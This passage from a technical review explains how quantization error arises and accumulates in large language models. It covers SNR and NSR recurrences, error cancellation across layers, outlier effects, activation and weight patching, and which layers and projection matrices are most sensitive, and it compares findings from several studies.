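| 2 | (1, 10, 1, 1) | 7.2 | −10.5 | −1.1 | −2.3 |

At 2 bits, the second weight rounds to zero, so most of the error is in that weight. The input that contains the 10 points in almost the same direction as the error, and N rises by 11 decibels.

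### Which term changes with bits, method and task

The number of bits affects the source SNR almost entirely through M. With GPTQ, M fell steadily as the number of bits dropped from 8 to 2, and the source SNR fell with it. N changed only slightly, and S cannot change with the number of bits because it depends only on the original weights and the text.

A formula from Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, predicts the size of the drop. For a matrix on a uniform grid with b bits and unrounded inputs, the SNR as a plain ratio is approximately

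12 · (2^b − 1)² · C · A

C is the concentration of the weights, their total energy divided by the squared ranges that the grid has to cover. It is low when one large weight stretches the grid. A is the alignment between weights and inputs, the quantity that underlies S, averaged over the rows. Each extra bit adds about 6 decibels, but the exact formula gives slightly larger losses at low bit widths, 6.6 decibels from 4 bits to 3 and 7.4 from 3 bits to 2.

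The formula treats rounding errors as independent of one another, which amounts to fixing N at its value for random noise. In tests that rounded both weights and inputs, its predictions were close to the measured SNR between 5 and 50 decibels for most matrices in two small Llama and Qwen models. Federici and colleagues also found that A was much lower for the value, output and down projections than for the other matrices, so the same grid does more damage there.

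At 3 bits, SpQR had the highest source SNR, with a higher M and a lower N than the other quantization methods. AWQ had a competitive M, but its larger N offset part of that advantage. Round-to-nearest had a low M and a high N. Its low M must come from the grid, because rounding each weight to the nearest point already gives the smallest weight error possible on that grid.

GPTQ's main weakness was a low M, which follows from its design. It minimizes ‖WX − ŴX‖², which is proportional to the sum of δᵀΣδ over all rows, with Σ computed from the calibration text. GPTQ can therefore produce a larger weight error if that error has little effect on the layer's output for the calibration inputs, which lowers N but also lowers M.

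M is the same for every task because it depends only on the weights and their errors. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K had a lower source SNR than WikiText-2 and HellaSwag, mainly because its N was larger, meaning that inputs from math problems align more strongly with the rounding errors. This may help explain why models lose more accuracy on reasoning benchmarks than on commonsense ones at 3 bits.

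Every GSM8K sequence opens with the same five worked examples, so their hidden states are identical each time. This weakens the measurement, because the value of N for GSM8K is based on less varied text than the value for WikiText-2.

### Splitting the error of a whole layer

Source SNR describes the output of one matrix with clean inputs. In a running quantized model, every layer after the first receives a hidden state that is already wrong. Let H be the full-precision hidden state entering a layer and Ĥ the quantized model's. Let F be the full-precision layer, including the addition to the residual stream, and F̂ its quantized version. The error after the layer is

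T = F̂(Ĥ) − F(H)

Zhou and colleagues split it into three parts, T = P + C + I:

- Propagated error, P = F(Ĥ) − F(H), is the effect of the wrong input on a layer with exact weights.
- Source error, C = F̂(H) − F(H), is the effect of the rounded weights on an exact input.
- Interaction, I = F̂(Ĥ) − F(Ĥ) − F̂(H) + F(H), is the amount by which the effect of the rounded weights changes when the input is wrong too.

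The three lines sum to F̂(Ĥ) − F(H), so this split is also exact. Measuring it takes two extra passes through each layer to compute F(Ĥ), the exact layer applied to the quantized model's hidden state, and F̂(H), the quantized layer applied to the exact hidden state.

For example, suppose a layer's hidden state is a single number, which F multiplies by 1.5 and F̂ multiplies by 1.4. If the input is 10 in the full-precision model and 11 in the quantized one, the outputs are 15 and 15.4, so the total error T is 0.4. The wrong input alone gives P = 1.5, the wrong weight alone gives C = −1, and the interaction is −0.1. P and C are both larger in magnitude than T because they have opposite signs and partly cancel.

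### How the error accumulates

To follow the error through many layers, the team used the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR), which is the inverse of SNR as a plain ratio, so larger values are worse. R_ℓ is the NSR of the hidden state entering layer ℓ, and Q_ℓ is the NSR that the source error alone would give at the layer's output:

R_ℓ = ‖Ĥ − H‖² / ‖H‖²

Q_ℓ = ‖C‖² / ‖F(H)‖²

The gain G_ℓ is the NSR of the propagated error at the output divided by the NSR at the input:

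G_ℓ = ( ‖P‖² / ‖F(H)‖² ) / R_ℓ

A gain above 1 means that the layer amplifies the error it receives, and a gain below 1 means that it shrinks it. Expanding the square of P + C + I gives

R_(ℓ+1) = G_ℓ R_ℓ + Q_ℓ + D_ℓ

where D_ℓ collects the energy of I and the overlaps between P, C and I. In the single-number example, the overlap between P and C cancels most of the error, so leaving out D would be a bad approximation. Vectors with thousands of entries that have no particular relation to each other are nearly perpendicular, so their overlap is small. The working approximation is therefore

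R_(ℓ+1) ≈ G_ℓ R_ℓ + Q_ℓ

If the NSR starts at zero, each layer's source error reaches the output multiplied by the gains of all later layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each layer adds Q = 0.01, and all layers have the same gain.

| Gain per layer | Final NSR | Final SNR | Share from the first 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 7.9 dB | 31% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 4.9 dB | 50% |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | −3.0 dB | 82% |

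Layers with identical rounding errors can thus leave the signal largely intact or produce noise twice as strong as the signal. With a gain of 0.95, the NSR can never exceed 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, however many layers the model has. With a gain of 1.1, the NSR has no limit, and the earliest layers contribute most of the noise because more layers amplify their errors.

In the recurrence, if the gains stay the same, multiplying every Q by some factor multiplies the final NSR by that factor. Going from 4 bits to 3 raises Q about 4.6 times by the formula of Federici and colleagues, so a final NSR of 0.05 would become 0.23.

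### What the measurements show

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen3 models after 3-bit GPTQ quantization. Propagated error was the largest part of the total error in the early, middle and late thirds of the network on all three texts. Source error was noticeable in the early layers and minor in later ones. The gain stayed above 1 through much of the middle of the smaller models and close to 1 in the larger ones.

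Most of the error in later layers is inherited from earlier ones, largely because error accumulates. If every layer adds the same error and passes on earlier error unchanged (a gain of 1), the tenth layer's own error is only a tenth of the total at its output. A large error at layer 25 mostly comes from layers 0 to 24, so a study that ranked layers by the total error in their hidden states would misidentify the worst ones.

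The team also calculated the NSR from the recurrence without D, using the measured values of G and Q, and compared the result with the actual NSR. On a logarithmic scale, R² was 0.98 on HellaSwag and 0.92 on GSM8K, where some layers of Qwen3-8B deviated noticeably. Because the team measured G in the same quantized model whose error the recurrence reconstructs, this comparison tests whether D is small but does not predict the error.

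These results are weaker because the shares and gains come from total energies across all channels, the kind of summary that failed to order models by size. If a few huge channels dominate the energy, the gains mostly describe those channels. The team also tracked the median channel, where larger models had both lower source error and lower total error in most layers. It would be worth computing the gain for typical channels too.

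### Why errors grow more slowly than they could

The theoretical limits on error growth are far worse than anything in these measurements. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives the bound

‖final error‖ ≤ Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ · Π_(m>ℓ) (1 + K_m)

where ε_ℓ limits the length of layer ℓ's source error, and K_m is the most by which the update in layer m can magnify a change in its input. If every K were 0.1, an error from the first of 32 layers could become 19 times as long by the output, with 368 times the energy. No factor in the product can be less than 1, so the bound allows only for growth. It also adds the errors as though they all pointed the same way.

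In trained models, the layers partly cancel the errors they receive. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, studied Qwen3-32B after rounding its weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from Nvidia. If e is the error entering a layer and u is the error in the update that the layer adds, then

‖e + u‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 e·u

The last term is negative when the new error u points against the old error e. Even a slightly negative cosine between them has a large effect when e is much longer than u. If their lengths are 10 and 3, perpendicular errors raise the total energy from 100 to 109. With a cosine of −0.1, the total rises only to 103, a third of that increase.

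In 82.5% of the layers, the new error pointed against the error inherited from earlier layers. Over the whole model, this cancelled 63.4% of the growth in relative error that the layers' updates would otherwise have caused. Another 18.4% was offset because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, which makes the same error a smaller fraction of it.

Training creates this cancellation. A randomly initialized Qwen3-32B had almost the same relative rounding error in its weights as the trained model, but its final hidden-state error was 6.7 times as large relative to the signal. The two terms together cancelled only 0.09% of the growth. Small rounding error in the weights is therefore not enough to explain why quantization works.

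Chen and colleagues also altered the errors directly. In layers 17 to 48 of the 64, they turned each new error perpendicular to the inherited one while keeping its length, and the final relative error rose by a factor of 2.94. When they instead reversed the new errors that had opposed the inherited ones, the final relative error rose by a factor of 8.41. The altered errors are artificial, but the experiment shows that cancellation limits error growth.

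The cancellation also helps explain why the shorter recurrence works. Chen and colleagues split each layer's new error into the layer's response to the error in its input and the direct effect of its rounded weights, and found that the response produced 99.9% of the cancellation. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, that response is mostly part of the propagated error, so it lowers the gain G, and the omitted term D is small.

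A layer can have a gain near or below 1 without correcting any error, because the gain also falls when the residual stream grows. If an error passed through a layer unchanged while the stream became 5% longer, the gain would be 1 / 1.05², or about 0.91. *LoaQ* (2025), which proposes a quantization method, similarly reports that the raw error in the residual stream keeps accumulating with depth, but the error after RMSNorm stops growing beyond a certain layer.

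Most of the remaining error is a change in the direction of the hidden state, which RMSNorm cannot remove. In Qwen3-32B, direction accounted for 88.9% to 98.7% of the squared relative error across the layers, and length accounted for the rest. These averages exclude about 0.28% of token positions, where the hidden state's length changed so much that they would have dominated the results.

### Why some texts suffer more

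The recurrence describes averages over many texts, but quantization harms some texts far more than others. Chang and colleagues found that the texts harmed most had hidden states with small norms in the full-precision model. To measure this link, they averaged the norm of the hidden state just after attention in the last layer over each text's tokens. The table gives the correlation between this average and the text's rise in NLL after 3-bit quantization.

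| Model | Average correlation | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −0.58 to −0.74 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.76 | −0.75 to −0.76 |
| Mistral-12B | −0.78 | −0.71 to −0.83 |
| Llama3-70B | −0.80 | −0.78 to −0.81 |

Squaring these averages shows that the length accounts for between 44% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 64% (Llama3-70B) of the variation in error. The correlation grew stronger toward the last layers.

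The direction of this result is surprising because large inputs magnify weight errors. Chang and colleagues propose an explanation based on RMSNorm. In the upper layers of all four models, the texts most affected by quantization had shorter vectors than the control texts before RMSNorm and longer ones after it.

Outliers, the few enormous entries that supply most of the residual stream's length, cause this reversal. The team computed kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized entries, and found that the most affected texts have fewer or weaker outliers. Outliers increase the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, and RMSNorm's learned weights γ are tiny for the largest outliers. In layer 40 of Llama3-70B, for example, the median weight was 0.155 and the weight on the most active entry was 0.0195. In layer 20 of Mistral-12B, these values were 0.859 and 0.0016, though some of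 Mistral's smaller outliers had weights above the median.

Suppose that γ is (0.1, 1, 1, 1) and that two texts have the hidden states below.

| | Before RMSNorm | Length before | After RMSNorm | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong outlier | (10, 1, 1, 1) | 10.1 | (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.39 |
| Weak outlier | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.5 | (0.17, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 1.01 |

The text with the weak outlier starts with a vector about a third as long as the other text's and ends with one 2.6 times as long. A rounding error of 0.1 in the weight for the second entry causes an output error of 0.058 on this text and 0.020 on the other.

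A longer input alone cannot explain the damage, because it magnifies the correct part of a matrix's output along with the error. Doubling every input leaves M, S and N unchanged. The damage must arise in the next step, when the layer adds its output to the residual stream. In the example, the error is 1.7% of the stream's length for the text with the weak outlier and 0.2% for the other. A short stream therefore has both a larger error and less signal, which means a higher Q in the recurrence.

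In this account, only the reversal and the values of γ were measured directly. The link between a short residual stream and a large final error is a correlation across texts. So is the link between the length of an MLP's input and the error in its output. That correlation was above 0.6 in most upper layers, but the output error also includes errors from earlier layers. Chang and colleagues hypothesize that these errors build up over many layers and cause the final rise in NLL.

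A third property of the texts could cause both the short streams and the large errors. One candidate is how much a text's NLL can rise, since texts that the full-precision model predicts well may also have weaker outliers. Comparing texts with similar full-precision NLL would reduce this problem. A stronger test would change the size of the outliers in both models while keeping the text fixed, and measure whether the quantization error also changes.

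## Finding where the damage starts

A layer-wise readout shows the depth at which a quantized model's predictions diverge from the original's, but the rounding errors responsible may occur many layers earlier. Finding them requires changing part of the computation and measuring the effect on the output.

### Four interventions

- Patch clean activations into the quantized model. Both models process the same text, and a value from the full-precision run replaces its counterpart in the quantized run. If the output recovers, the clean value was enough to repair it, and the rounded layers after that point can still use it.
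- Restore chosen weights to 16 bits and leave the rest quantized. The recovery shows what rounding those weights costs in a model whose other weights are rounded too.
- Quantize one layer or component and leave the rest in 16 bits. The loss shows how much damage those weights do alone, with exact inputs and exact layers after them.
- Quantize layers 0 to k and leave the later layers in 16 bits. Repeating this with larger values of k shows how the damage builds up with depth, and whether exact later layers can undo it.

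Suppose a model has three layers that multiply their input by 2, 3 and 5, and the model's input is 10. Rounding changes the weights to 2.2, 3 and 5.1.

| Run | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 300 | 0 |
| All layers quantized | 336.6 | 36.6 |
| Patch the output of layer 2 | 306 | 6 |
| Restore the weight of layer 2 | 336.6 | 36.6 |
| Restore the weight of layer 1 | 306 | 6 |
| Quantize only layer 1 | 330 | 30 |
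| Quantize only layer 2 | 300 | 0 |
| Quantize layers 1 and 2 | 330 | 30 |

Rounding doesn't change the weight of layer 2, but patching that layer's output still removes 84% of the error, because the clean value includes the exact result of layer 1. A successful patch therefore shows only that some of the error arose at or before the patched value. Restoring or quantizing the weights one layer at a time identifies layer 1 as the main cause.

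Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Weight Patching* when they compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. A component can look important under activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier components. They therefore copied weights instead of activations from the trained model into the base model and kept the input fixed. The weights that best restored the trained behavior were in shallow layers, and attention heads in the middle layers mostly combined and passed on the shallow layers' output.

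Tests on weights have a different weakness. Restoring one layer may help little because its input is still noisy, and quantizing one layer alone misses any damage that appears only when other layers are rounded too. *ScaleBITS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing how many bits each weight gets, reports that a weight's sensitivity is not fixed, so measuring it once on the full-precision model is not enough.

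To compare interventions, it helps to express each result as a share of the gap between the quantized and full-precision models:

recovery = ( NLL_quantized − NLL_repaired ) / ( NLL_quantized − NLL_full )

Recovery is 0 if the intervention changes nothing, 1 if it restores the full-precision value, and negative if it makes the model worse, but it can also exceed 1. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026), which studies models with 4-bit activations, restoring the clean outputs of 30 attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B gave a recovery of 1.78, meaning the patched model predicted the target better than the original did. This can happen when some quantization errors raise the target's probability and others lower it, and the patch removes mostly the harmful ones. High recovery therefore does not prove that the patched model computes the answer as the original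 does.

### Late weights and MLP gates at 3 bits

Chang and colleagues quantized Mistral-12B to 3 bits with AWQ, then restored the last seven layers to 16 bits. On the web texts that quantization had harmed most, this lowered perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the full-precision model.

That is a recovery of 17%, and the seven layers are 17.5% of the model's 40 layers. The late weights therefore cause about as much damage as they would if every layer contributed equally, so they are not the main source.

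The team then patched activations at every layer in the upper half of each model. The gate and up outputs are the two vectors the MLP multiplies together. The table gives perplexity on the texts most affected by quantization.

| Model and 3-bit method | 16-bit | 3-bit | Patch MLP output | Patch gate | Patch up | Patch attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AWQ | 9.42 | 12.26 | 9.73 | 10.20 | 12.64 | 11.12 |
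| Qwen2.5-7B, NormalFloat | 9.42 | 12.53 | 9.66 | 10.61 | 12.97 | 11.35 |
| Llama3-8B, AWQ | 5.62 | 10.68 | 5.95 | 6.42 | 9.97 | 9.27 |
| Llama3-8B, NormalFloat | 5.62 | 11.02 | 5.92 | 6.43 | 10.48 | 9.49 |
| Mistral-12B, AWQ | 5.60 | 8.67 | 6.05 | 6.13 | 12.49 | 7.61 |
| Mistral-12B, NormalFloat | 5.60 | 10.14 | 5.92 | 7.12 | 13.75 | 8.71 |
| Llama3-70B, AWQ | 2.66 | 5.25 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 3.24 | 4.73 |

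Clean MLP outputs gave a recovery of 82% to 96%, and clean gate outputs alone gave 58% to 85%. Clean attention outputs gave 15% to 37%. Chang and colleagues call the effect of attention marginal, but that description fits Llama3-70B better than Qwen2.5-7B, where clean attention outputs closed more than a third of the gap.

The gate outputs are wrong mainly because the hidden states entering the gates are already wrong, not because the gate weights are rounded. Two further tests on Llama3-8B with NormalFloat separated these effects. Giving the rounded gate weights clean inputs lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, almost as low as with clean gate outputs (6.43). Restoring the gate weights to 16 bits but leaving the inputs noisy lowered it only to 10.45.

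Patching the MLP outputs at every upper layer also brings in much of the full-precision model's computation. That model computes each MLP output from its own residual stream, so the patched value depends on full-precision weights in all the earlier layers, including the lower half of the network. By the last layer, half of the model's MLP updates have come from the full-precision run. The 92% recovery on Llama3-8B with NormalFloat therefore doesn't measure the share of the damage that the upper MLPs cause. Patching one layer at a time would bring in less full-precision computation, and so would running the full-precision MLP on the quantized model's own noisy input.

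The result is still informative, because the patch leaves in place any error already in the stream at the middle of the network, as well as the errors from the upper attention blocks. These errors do little harm when the upper MLPs' updates are clean, so most of the damage probably arises when those MLPs process a noisy input and add a wrong update to the stream.

### Why one clean factor can make things worse

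Patching only the up output raised perplexity on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-12B. On Mistral with AWQ it went from 8.67 to 12.49, so the model did far worse with a clean value than with a noisy one. The likely reason is that the MLP multiplies the two vectors. Let g and u be the exact gate and up entries, and a and b their errors. The error in the product is

(g + a)(u + b) − gu = ua + (g + a)b

Patching the up output removes the term (g + a)b and leaves ua. If the two terms had opposite signs, they partly canceled, and the patch removes that cancellation. Patching the gate leaves only gb, which is small when the exact gate entry g is close to zero. The table shows an entry that the gate should suppress but rounding errors let through.

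| | Gate | Up | Product | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Quantized | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Patch up only | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Patch gate only | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Measuring how often the two error terms have opposite signs in Mistral would test this explanation. The explanation also has to allow for differences between models. Chang and colleagues describe the up patch as ineffective, but on Llama3-70B it lowered perplexity from 5.25 to 3.24, a recovery of 71%.

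The same thing can happen with any partial repair. If two errors cancel, fixing only one exposes the other, so a repair that makes the model worse is not evidence that the repaired component was working correctly.

### The last token of the subject

A much smaller patch replaces one hidden state, at one layer and one token position. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou and colleagues tested such patches on the factual questions that a model answered correctly at 16 bits but incorrectly after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. For each layer and position, they measured how much the 16-bit hidden state raised the probability of the right answer.

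The patches helped most at the last token of the subject, in the early layers. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is", this would be the final token of "Faso", the first position at which the model has processed the whole name. Earlier work on unquantized models had found that models look up facts about the subject at this position.

A patch after an early layer can only remove errors that already exist there. The hotspot is therefore good evidence that rounding has already damaged the hidden state at the subject by the early layers, and that the later 4-bit layers can still produce the right answer from a clean version of it. It does not measure how much of the final error started there, because many of these questions were probably near-ties, where a small improvement could change the answer. Recovery at the last token of the prompt after the last layer is not evidence about the cause, because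 a clean hidden state there restores the full-precision answer by construction, provided the final norm and unembedding are unquantized.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a zeroing test, which needs only one model at a time. They set the hidden state at one layer and position to zero and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. A large drop means that the model depends on that state to produce the answer. The 16-bit and 4-bit models both depended on the last token of the subject, at the same layers. This held even on questions that the 4-bit model got wrong, so quantization had not moved the computation to other positions or layers.

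The drops were smaller in the 4-bit model, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that its states are less precise. But the 4-bit model starts with a lower probability for the right answer on these questions, so zeroing the states at the subject would produce smaller drops even if those states were as precise as the original ones. Dividing each drop by the starting probability would help separate the two effects.

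Zeroing also gives the later layers an input unlike anything they receive in normal use, which can break the computation for reasons unrelated to the fact in question. Zeroing is better suited to comparing two models than to measuring how important one state is.

### Quantizing the first layers, or one layer at a time

To find which rounded weights cause the damage, Zhou and colleagues built models with 4-bit weights in layers 0 to k and 16-bit weights in the rest. They tested these models on the same failed questions. Because of how the questions were chosen, accuracy is always 100% with no layers quantized and 0% with all of them quantized, so only the results for partly quantized models are informative.

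In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy dropped sharply after only the first few layers, while in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B it declined smoothly across the network. Quantizing one layer at a time split the models the same way. The early layers were very sensitive in Llama and Mistral, while sensitivity was spread evenly across the layers in Qwen and Gemma.

The team's repairs followed this pattern. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits added an average of 0.25 bits per weight and raised accuracy on the failed questions from 0% to 66.9% in Mistral, with a similar result in Llama. For Qwen and Gemma, the team instead kept the weights it judged most vulnerable at higher precision, wherever they were in the model. This added 0.1 bits per weight, and accuracy reached 40.2% in Qwen and 33.9% in Gemma. The difference between the two pairs of models is hard to interpret because both the strategy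 and the number of extra bits changed.

Other single-layer tests agree only in part, and they differ in what they measure:

- *MXSens* (2026) measured the error in the final output after quantizing one layer. Early layers were the most sensitive in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, because later layers amplified their errors. In Qwen1.5-7B the middle layers were the most sensitive.
- *SliderQuant* (2026) measured perplexity on Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Both shallow and deep layers were more sensitive than the middle ones. This test also rounded the activations to 4 bits, which may account for some of the sensitivity of the deep layers.

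The rounding method affects layer sensitivity profiles. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) used round-to-nearest when it quantized single layers to 3 bits, because GPTQ partly compensates for its own errors. A GPTQ profile would reflect both how sensitive a layer is and how well GPTQ compensates in that layer. Round-to-nearest is therefore better for measuring a layer's sensitivity to rounding in general, but a test meant to explain why a particular GPTQ model fails should use that model's own weights.

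None of these tests distinguishes a large rounding error from a small one that later layers enlarge. For example, a first layer with an ordinary rounding error can look very sensitive if that error grows on the way to the output. Measuring the error both right after the quantized layer and at the output would show whether it started large or grew later.

### Why an early error appears late

Chang and colleagues saw no obvious gap before layer 33, while the tests on Llama and Mistral-7B traced much of the damage to the first few layers. Both findings can hold in a single model. On the questions that 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, the logit lens did not show the right answer until the middle-to-late layers, even in the 16-bit model. Yet rounding only the first few layers made the model fail on many of the same questions. The early errors build up in the residual stream, but the lens can show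 their effect only once the original model's answer becomes readable.

The restoration test on Mistral-12B fits this account but is less specific. It shows that most of the damage occurs before layer 33, but more than four-fifths of the model's layers come before that point. Restoring the first seven layers instead of the last seven would use the same amount of memory and show whether the early layers matter more than average in that model too.

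### Restoring one layer at a time

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested restoration on more models than anyone else. They rounded the weights of nine Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenLLaMA models to 4 bits, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy on 22 tasks each change recovered.

In most models the damage was spread out. When the team restored layers one after another, starting with those that recovered the most on their own, they needed about 20% of the layers on average to recover half of the loss, 49% for three-quarters and 73% for nine-tenths. They ranked the layers on the same tasks used for scoring, so with a ranking made in advance they would have to restore even more layers. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where restoring three layers recovered almost the whole loss.

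The paper says that no single layer accounts for more than about 44% of the damage in any model, but one layer in its Mistral-7B results recovers 50.9%. The damage in Mistral is therefore more concentrated than the text suggests, though this does not change the general conclusion.

All three Llama 3 models in the study, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, recovered most from layer 1, the second layer. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues, whose Llama repair protected layers 0 and 1. The two groups' results differ for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Hu and Ramachandran found Mistral-7B's most valuable layer at the very end of the network, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the early layers most sensitive. Hu and Ramachandran also found three critical layers in Qwen3-8B, a model in which Zhou and colleagues had found sensitivity spread evenly across layers.

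Different quantization grids may explain the disagreement. Hu and Ramachandran used one scale for each row of a matrix, while Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ with a scale for every 128 weights. Using one scale per row does the most damage in layers that contain a few very large weights, and smaller groups confine that damage to fewer weights. Hu and Ramachandran's results support this explanation, because changing from rows to groups of 128 recovered 76.6% of Qwen3-8B's loss without restoring any layer. The tasks also differed, which may have contributed. Anyone who claims that "layer n is critical" should therefore name the rounding scheme as well as the model.

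Their study also tested whether measurements that need less compute can predict which layers to restore, but finding those layers still required restoring layers and measuring the result. Activation patching pointed to the first and last MLPs, yet restoring the first and last layers recovered at most 13% of the loss in six of the nine models. Only Mistral-7B recovered much, at 55.5%. Weight reconstruction error was no better at predicting which layers to restore. The three critical layers of Qwen3-8B had some of the smallest reconstruction errors, and protecting them reduced the total error by only about 7%.

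Extra bits may repair more of the damage when used for smaller quantization groups than for raising the precision of selected layers. Quantizing weights in groups of 128 instead of by row adds about 0.146 bits per weight. On the eight models that allowed this grouping, it recovered between 33% and 79% of the loss. Using the same number of extra bits to raise the best layers to 8 bits recovered between 3% and 55%, and at least 21 percentage points less than grouping on every model.

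### Which matrices are most fragile

Zhou and colleagues also quantized one type of matrix at a time across all layers, keeping the others in 16 bits. The table shows accuracy on the questions that each fully quantized 4-bit model got wrong, so a lower number means quantizing that type alone does more damage.

| Only these matrices at 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
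| All | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole MLP | 38.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Gate and up | 70.7% | 86.6% | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| Down | 49.6% | 45.8% | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Whole attention block | 53.9% | 61.9% | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Query and key | 89.7% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 76.1% |
| Value | 54.4% | 65.7% | 69.0% | 61.1% |
| Output | 88.6% | 89.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |

Rounding the down and value projections causes most of the damage in Llama and Mistral. Their size cannot explain this, since Llama's down projections have half as many weights as its gate and up projections combined, and its value projections have a fifth as many as its query and key projections combined. Rounding the value projections alone lowered Llama's score by 45.6 points, almost as much as rounding the whole attention block (46.1).

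Federici and colleagues found poor input alignment in the value, output and down projections. This explains part of the pattern, since the value and down projections are fragile. But the output projection is among the most robust in every column of the table, so a large relative error in its result evidently does little damage.

Zhou and colleagues describe Qwen and Gemma as balanced, with no component that stands out. This fits Qwen's MLP, where the losses from rounding the gate and up projections and from rounding the output projections are within a point of each other. It is less accurate for Gemma, where those losses are 49.3 and 18.2 points. Gemma's gate and up projections are more fragile than its down projections, the reverse of Llama's order.

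The losses from rounding different parts of a model overlap, so they are not shares of the total damage. In Llama, rounding only the MLPs loses 62 points and rounding only the attention blocks loses 46. These sum to 108 out of a possible 100 because many questions fail under either kind of rounding. In Gemma, rounding the whole MLP does slightly less damage than rounding only the gate and up projections. The errors may partly cancel, or the difference of about 27 of 774 questions may be chance.

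A component can tolerate errors in its own weights and still be very sensitive to errors in its input. This is why the gate results from Chang and colleagues are consistent with the Llama column, where quantizing the gate and up weights does less harm than quantizing the down weights. They found that clean gate outputs repair most of the damage, but restoring the gate weights themselves did little. The clean outputs helped because they removed errors that the gates had received from elsewhere.

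### Large weight changes that cost little

In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah and colleagues conclude that the query and key projections are the most sensitive to quantization and the value and output projections are more stable. Zhou and colleagues' results put these attention matrices in nearly the opposite order. In their table, rounding the query and key projections does the least damage in Llama and Mistral, and only rounding the output projections does less in Qwen and Gemma. The order in Llama is the same at 2 bits, so the number of bits does not explain the disagreement.

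The two studies measured different things. Rababah and colleagues compared the weights before and after rounding and never quantized one component alone. For each matrix, they computed the skewness and kurtosis of the weights, which describe the shape of their distribution, and the KL divergence between the weight histograms before and after rounding. The differences were largest for the query and key projections in llama.cpp's 3-bit and 2-bit formats.

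A histogram shows how many weights have each value, but not which weights those are. Shuffling the weights in a matrix would ruin the layer without changing the histogram. But rounding can change the histogram greatly even if each weight barely changes, because it moves a smooth spread of weights onto a few grid points.

In their own data, this divergence tracks damage only loosely. For the query and key projections, it rises above 5 in the 3-bit format but is only about 0.75 in the 2-bit one, even though the 2-bit models are clearly worse, with perplexity on WikiText-2 rising from 11.44 to 16.95 for Llama-3.2-3B. llama.cpp's mixed formats can also give different matrices different numbers of bits, which would make some matrices look more stable than others for reasons unrelated to the model.

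Even an accurate measure of how far each weight moves would be incomplete. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, estimate the damage from rounding a weight w by multiplying the change in the weight by the gradient of the loss L, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight:

L(Q(w)) − L(w) ≈ ∂L/∂w · ( Q(w) − w )

The query and key weights can change more than the others and still affect the loss less, because the effect of a change also depends on the gradient. A weight that moves by 0.1 where the gradient is 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.001, while one that moves by 0.01 where the gradient is 1 changes it by about 0.01, ten times as much.

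The softmax in attention is a plausible reason why errors in queries and keys have a small effect. These errors change the scores that determine where a head attends, but the resulting change in attention is often small. If two positions have scores of 8 and 2, the first gets 99.8% of the attention, and an error that lowers its score to 7 still leaves it 99.3%. An error in the value at that position passes into the head's output almost in full. Attention that is spread over many positions is less protected from score errors, so the advantage of queries and keys over values should depend on the task.

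Xiao and colleagues tested the gradient estimate by using it to choose which weights to protect. They quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 3 bits with GPTQ but kept a small fraction of the weights (usually about 0.35%) at 16 bits. They varied only the rule for selecting those weights. Choosing the largest weights gave 59.8% on MMLU, choosing by the size of the gradient gave 62.1%, and multiplying the gradient by the rounding change gave 63.2%. The full-precision model scored 66.5%. Multiplying the gradient by the weight's own size instead of its rounding change worked equally well (63.3%), so most of the improvement came from the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight.

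## Telling a weakened signal from a broken computation

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou and colleagues argue that a quantized model can give a wrong answer through two different kinds of failure. In signal degradation, the model's components still follow their normal pattern of computation, but rounding errors build up as noise and make the result less precise. In computation collapse, components stop functioning, and the early layers lose the signal. The team found signal degradation in models with 4-bit GPTQ weights and computation collapse at 2 bits.

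The flat 2-bit lens curves described earlier fit this claim but don't show why the answer never appears. The team therefore compared the attention blocks, MLPs and hidden states of the quantized models with those of the 16-bit model. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on the questions that the 4-bit copy got wrong. They took most of the measurements at the last token of the subject.

| Measure | 4 bits | 2 bits |
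|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | slightly above the 16-bit model | high in every layer |
| Attention divergence from the 16-bit model | low | high |
| Gate inputs with the wrong sign | few | over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active neurons | high | about 0.1 |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs | about 0.8 | near 0 |
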